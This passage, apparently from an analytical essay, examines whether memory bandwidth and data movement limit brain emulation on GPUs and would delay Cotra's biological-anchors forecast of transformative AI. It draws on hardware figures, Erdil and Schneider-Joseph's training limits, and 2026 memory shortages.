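A preprint, *The Dimensionality Gap* (2026), goes further than Cannell and argues that brain emulation on GPUs faces three barriers that scaling alone cannot overcome, one of which is memory bandwidth. The preprint assumes 86 billion neurons that each fire once a second, with 7,000 synapses per neuron and 8 bytes of traffic per synaptic event. This comes to 4.8 × 10¹⁵ bytes a second, about 1,400 times the memory bandwidth of an H100.

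But the weights wouldn't fit on one H100. The preprint puts them at about 400 terabytes, which would take 5,000 H100s, and the combined peak bandwidth of those chips is 3.5 times what is required. Its better argument is that scattered reads reach only 1% to 10% of a GPU's peak bandwidth. If that is right, the 5,000 chips would reach about a thirtieth to a third of the required bandwidth.

Another barrier is that chips are flat. The brain's wiring uses three dimensions, and squeezing it onto a flat surface creates congestion that grows with the sixth root of the number of neurons. The preprint gives that root as 660 for the brain, but it is about 66. It then multiplies by 7,000 as if each synapse needed its own message across the chip, although one message can serve every receiving neuron in the same area. These errors make its estimate of the congestion much too high, though the congestion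 is real.

The last barrier is energy. The preprint estimates that an emulation would use up to 6 megawatts, compared with the brain's 20 watts. That estimate assumes an H100 does 10¹³ 16-bit operations a second, but the chip does about 10¹⁵. With the correct figure, 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 70 watts. Fetching the data would take much more power, because at the preprint's 640 picojoules for each 8-byte read from memory, 10¹⁴ reads a second would use 64 kilowatts. The correction weakens the overall energy estimate but strengthens the case that moving data takes more energy than arithmetic.

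According to the preprint, a cluster of 10⁴ to 10⁶ GPUs could overcome the barriers by brute force, but this would be impractical. The preprint also says that other routes to general intelligence, such as larger language models, might not need brain-like hardware.

### Smaller networks and memory beside arithmetic

The simplest way to avoid these limits is to use fewer weights. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, Marblestone suggested that many of the brain's neurons and synapses might exist to help it learn, and that a much smaller program might approximate what a trained brain does. If 10¹² one-byte weights were enough, they would fit on 13 H100s. But he also thought continuous learning might require that many neurons, in which case a smaller network might perform well but learn poorly. He also raised the possibility that much of the brain's hardware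 stores and looks up memories, which would make capacity harder to cut.

The other way is to put memory next to the arithmetic, as the brain does. Groq's chip can read all of its 230 megabytes in about 3 microseconds, so bandwidth would hardly matter, but storing 10¹⁴ one-byte weights would take about 435,000 chips. Cerebras's WSE-3, a chip released in 2024 and made from a whole silicon wafer, can read its 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory in about 2 microseconds. Storing the same weights would take about 2,300 wafers, nearly twice the number of H100s needed. With both designs, memory capacity runs out before bandwidth.

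Neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain's layout of neurons and synapses, also tend to keep memory close to computation, but memory bandwidth can still limit them. Cremonesi and Schürmann note that in SpiNNaker, a neuromorphic machine built for real-time simulation, each node's memory bandwidth strictly limits how much synaptic data it can use at each step. *The Dimensionality Gap* proposes stacking neuromorphic chips and joining them with optical links, but the target for its first design is 10⁹ neurons, about 1% of the brain's total.

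Special-purpose hardware has done best on small networks. Research groups compete to run a standard model of a small patch of cortex with about 77,000 neurons, roughly a millionth of the number in a human brain. *Constructive community race* (2025) cites one system, neuroAIx, that runs this model 20 times faster than real time.

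## How far would the objection move forecasts based on brain compute?

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors framework estimates when someone will be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, starts from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, the middle of Carlsmith's range. She raises this to 10¹⁶ for a comparable AI model, to allow for how unsophisticated AI designs were in 2020. From the ratio of arithmetic to weights in existing networks, she estimates that the model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ weights. Training it would then take:

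training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the FLOP the model performs per second of experience, and P is its number of weights. K·P^α is the number of training examples, which grows a little more slowly than the number of weights because α is about 0.8. H is the horizon, the length of experience needed to tell whether the model did well. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word, and might be years for running a company.

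Cotra did not know which horizon transformative AI would need, so she used three, and added three estimates taken from biology.

| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32, times about 1,000 | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | One weight per byte of the genome, with a horizon of years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
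| Medium horizon | Minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Hours to decades | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the chance that all six are too low. The lifetime median rises to 10²⁸ once she discounts amounts of computation that companies could already afford.

The anchors estimate the FLOP required with 2020 algorithms, and Cotra expected better algorithms to halve that requirement every two to three years. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. She expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years, although according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* it had recently been halving only every three to four years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a cap of 1% of the largest country's GDP. Her median date for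 when that spending would buy enough FLOP for transformative AI was 2052.

### What the forecast already allows for

This date could be too early if memory is a limit. The finished model might cost more to run than an estimate based on its FLOP/s, training might leave much of the hardware's arithmetic capacity unused, or memory bandwidth might improve more slowly than FLOP/s.

Cotra's price forecast already accounts for part of the objection. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a review of the hardware side of her framework, reports that she assumed a utilisation of about one third, so only a fall below that level would add to her costs. She also explained how the price of a FLOP might fall 144-fold in about 20 years. A factor of six came from designing chips for AI, which included easing the bottleneck in the links between them. Without any of that sixfold gain, her price trend would take another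 6.5 years to make up the difference.

Cotra gave less attention to memory itself. Her anchors use the number of weights to estimate how much training data a model needs, not how much memory it takes up. Some forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament thought computing prices might fall more slowly as designers shifted effort from arithmetic to memory. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* notes that Cotra did not mention this possibility.

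### Running the model

Storing Cotra's model would take far more chips than running its arithmetic. Five H100s could supply 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at their peak rate, but 3 × 10¹⁴ one-byte weights would fill the memory of 3,750 H100s. At an illustrative $2 an hour per chip, running one copy would cost $7,500 an hour instead of the $10 implied by arithmetic alone. If 750 copies shared the weights, they would use all of the chips' arithmetic capacity, and the cost would fall to $10 an hour per copy.

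This hardly affects Cotra's date, which depends on when someone can afford to train the model. A three-month training run of 10³¹ FLOP, her short-horizon median, would take about two billion H100s at one-third utilisation. Anyone who could pay for that could also pay for 3,750 chips to hold the trained model. The running cost affects how widely people could use the model at first, especially if each copy learned separately.

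### Why training suffers less from memory bandwidth

Training applies each weight to many words at once, so it benefits from batching without needing many simultaneous users. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, show how much a chip must reuse the numbers it loads from memory. Multiplying two square matrices of side n takes n³ multiply-and-add steps but moves only 3n² numbers to or from memory. The work per number therefore grows with n, and at 8-bit precision an H100 can compute without waiting for memory once n reaches about 900.

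When a model generates text for one user, one side of a matrix in the calculation is one token long, but in training it can be thousands. For the language model Falcon-180B, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that each GPU multiplied matrices of about 12,288 × 6,144 by matrices of about 6,144 × 2,048. At one byte per number, that gives nearly 1,400 multiply-and-adds per byte, more than four times what an H100 needs.

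This advantage depends on learning from many examples in parallel. A child learns from a single stream of experience, and a machine that learned the same way would have a batch size of one.

### Limits on the largest training runs

Even with batching within each chip, data still has to move between chips. As a developer spreads a training run over more GPUs, each one gets a smaller piece of every matrix and has to exchange more data per operation. Larger batches would help, but beyond a certain size, extra examples add little to what the model learns at each step.

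Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled this for a simplified network of 100 blocks, with a batch of 4 million tokens and a three-month run. They used the "Chinchilla" rule of about 20 training tokens per weight. With H100s in groups of eight, utilisation drops below 80% of what a single GPU sustains once the training run exceeds about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The threshold is slightly higher for the older A100, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because the H100's arithmetic speed improved more than its bandwidth.

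Past that point, adding GPUs still speeds up training, but less and less efficiently. They suggest utilisation might typically fall in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs. On that basis, a cluster a thousand times larger than the efficient size would run at a tenth to a sixth of full efficiency.

Latency limits the size of a training run, however many GPUs are used. Each block needs two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, and each takes at least 9 microseconds, including the time to send results between chips. One training step on 100 blocks therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so at most about 2.2 billion steps fit in three months. At 4 million tokens a step, that is enough data for a model with 4.4 × 10¹⁴ weights. Training takes six operations per weight per token, so the largest possible run is about 2 × 10³¹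 FLOP.

By the Chinchilla rule, training Cotra's model, which has 3 × 10¹⁴ weights, would take about 10³¹ FLOP, matching her short-horizon median. That is half the ceiling but 500 times the training compute at which utilisation starts to fall. Her lifetime anchor is below both limits. Her other four anchors, which together have 65% of her weight, are at least 150 times the ceiling.

The limits are uncertain and could change substantially. Both grow with the square of the batch size and of the training time, so a year-long run would raise the ceiling 16-fold. If useful batch sizes grow as fast as one study by the AI company DeepSeek suggests, utilisation would not fall until 3 × 10³³ FLOP, although Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this rather optimistic. Better hardware helps less. Cutting latency tenfold raises the 2 × 10²⁸ figure only to 10²⁹, while connecting every chip with NVIDIA's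 fastest links raises it to 4 × 10²⁹, and doing both raises it to 5 × 10³¹.

Better algorithms could also bring a large training run under the ceiling. The medium-horizon anchor is 1,500 times too large, but it would fit by about 2046 if the compute it requires halved every 2.5 years from 2020. That is before Cotra's median date, so on her own assumptions the ceiling might not have delayed the forecast much.

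Long horizons are harder to accommodate. Cotra expected that a model learning from years of experience would have to run thousands of forward passes (trips through the network) a second, because training would otherwise take too long. At 9 microseconds per multiplication, a 100-block network cannot exceed about 550 passes a second. If the model needed ten passes for each second of experience, a year of experience would take almost a week to process, and adding more hardware of the same kind would not shorten that time.

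### How fast each resource is growing

Arithmetic speed has usually grown faster than memory or link bandwidth, but the size of the gap depends on the period and the number format. The table compares the V100 (2017), the H100 (2022) and Rubin (2026), using Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figures for eight-GPU servers and NVIDIA's figures for single chips.

| Resource | V100 to H100 | Per year | H100 to Rubin | Per year |
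|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 7.9× | 51% | 4.0× | 42% |
| 8-bit arithmetic | – | – | 8.8× | 72% |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.7× | 30% | 5.7× | 55% |
| Memory capacity | 2.5× | 20% | 3.6× | 38% |
| Fastest links between chips | 3× | 25% | 3.3× | 35% |
| Network between servers | 8× | 52% | – | – |

Since 2022, memory bandwidth has grown faster than 16-bit arithmetic but slower than 8-bit arithmetic. Memory capacity and the speed of the fastest links have grown more slowly than both. These rates are per chip, not per dollar, so they do not directly show how the cost of each resource has changed.

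### Turning a penalty into years

If data movement makes training ten times as expensive, the delay depends on how quickly other improvements make up the loss:

delay in years = log(penalty) ÷ log(improvement per year)

If only falling prices offset a tenfold penalty, the delay would be log₂(10), or about 3.3, price halvings, which is 8.3 years at Cotra's 2.5 years per halving. Her forecast also includes better algorithms and rising spending, which shorten the delay. On her figures, spending would reach its cap in the early 2040s, so by 2052 only falling prices, better algorithms and economic growth would still help, and the delay would be about four years.

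Cotra was close on spending and the price of a FLOP but badly underestimated algorithmic progress, according to a 2025 comparison by John Crox. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses this comparison, which is based on data from the research group Epoch AI. Effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with how efficiently algorithms use it, grew 10.7-fold a year, not the 3.6-fold that Cotra and a later version of her model had assumed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates the gain from algorithms alone at about sixfold a year.

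| What makes up a tenfold loss | Improvement per year | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Prices halving every 3.5 years | 1.2× | 11.6 years |
| Prices halving every 2.5 years | 1.3× | 8.3 years |
| Cotra's prices and algorithms, with spending at its cap | 1.8× | 3.9 years |
| The same, with spending still doubling every two years | 2.5× | 2.6 years |
| Algorithms alone, as estimated by Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1.3 years |
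| All effective compute, on Epoch AI's data | 10.7× | 1.0 year |

Crox's corrected inputs move the later model's forecast to about 2030, and a tenfold penalty would delay it by about a year, to about 2031. Even a 750-fold penalty, the extra hardware needed to run a single copy of Cotra's model by itself, would take less than three years to make up at that pace, though it would take 24 years with falling prices alone.

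A widening gap between memory bandwidth and arithmetic would also move the forecasts only slightly. Ma and Patterson's figures for 2012 to 2022 imply that bandwidth fell behind arithmetic by about 17% a year. If bandwidth were the only limit on training, a ten-year wait would become 10.7 years at the recent growth rate of effective compute, or 11.4 years at 3.6-fold growth a year.

The estimates of short delays assume that better algorithms reduce data movement as well as arithmetic. A smaller model with the same abilities reduces both. But a method that cut arithmetic without reducing the number of weights to fetch would not help a machine limited by bandwidth. The estimates also assume that algorithmic progress stays this fast, and it may not.

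### Training compute in 2026

AI companies have made great progress with far less computation than most of the anchors imply is needed. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. That amount is less than a tenth of the lifetime anchor's original median and less than a hundred-thousandth of the short-horizon median. It is also at least 200 times smaller than the training runs at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall.

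This does not refute the anchors, because they assume 2020 algorithms. If algorithms improved sixfold a year for six years, 10²⁶ operations would be equivalent to about 5 × 10³⁰ in 2020 terms, close to the short-horizon median. At the threefold annual rate in Epoch AI's data, the equivalent would be only 7 × 10²⁸. The comparison is therefore too sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress to confirm any one anchor.

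These models show that very useful AI doesn't need a brain-sized network. The strongest ones often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. By the Chinchilla rule, a training run of 10²⁶ operations suits a model with about 0.9 trillion weights, some 300 times fewer than Cotra's. But success at software tasks does not mean these models match people at everything, such as learning continuously from experience, so they don't show that a machine can match the whole brain without brain-sized memory.

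Even so, memory has become a constraint on the whole industry. Supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of available memory capacity, according to the market researcher IDC (reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*, Android Authority, December 2026). The International Energy Agency also lists memory among the shortages limiting data centre growth (reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, Asianet Newsable, November 2026).

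The memory shortage raises the cost of a complete machine even if arithmetic keeps getting cheaper. If memory made up half of a machine's cost and its price doubled, the machine would cost 50% more. Cotra's price trend alone would offset that increase in about 1.5 years, while effective compute growing 10.7-fold a year would offset it in two months. The shortage could last longer than that because manufacturers need years to build new factories, but it reflects demand for today's models, not a physical limit on memory production.
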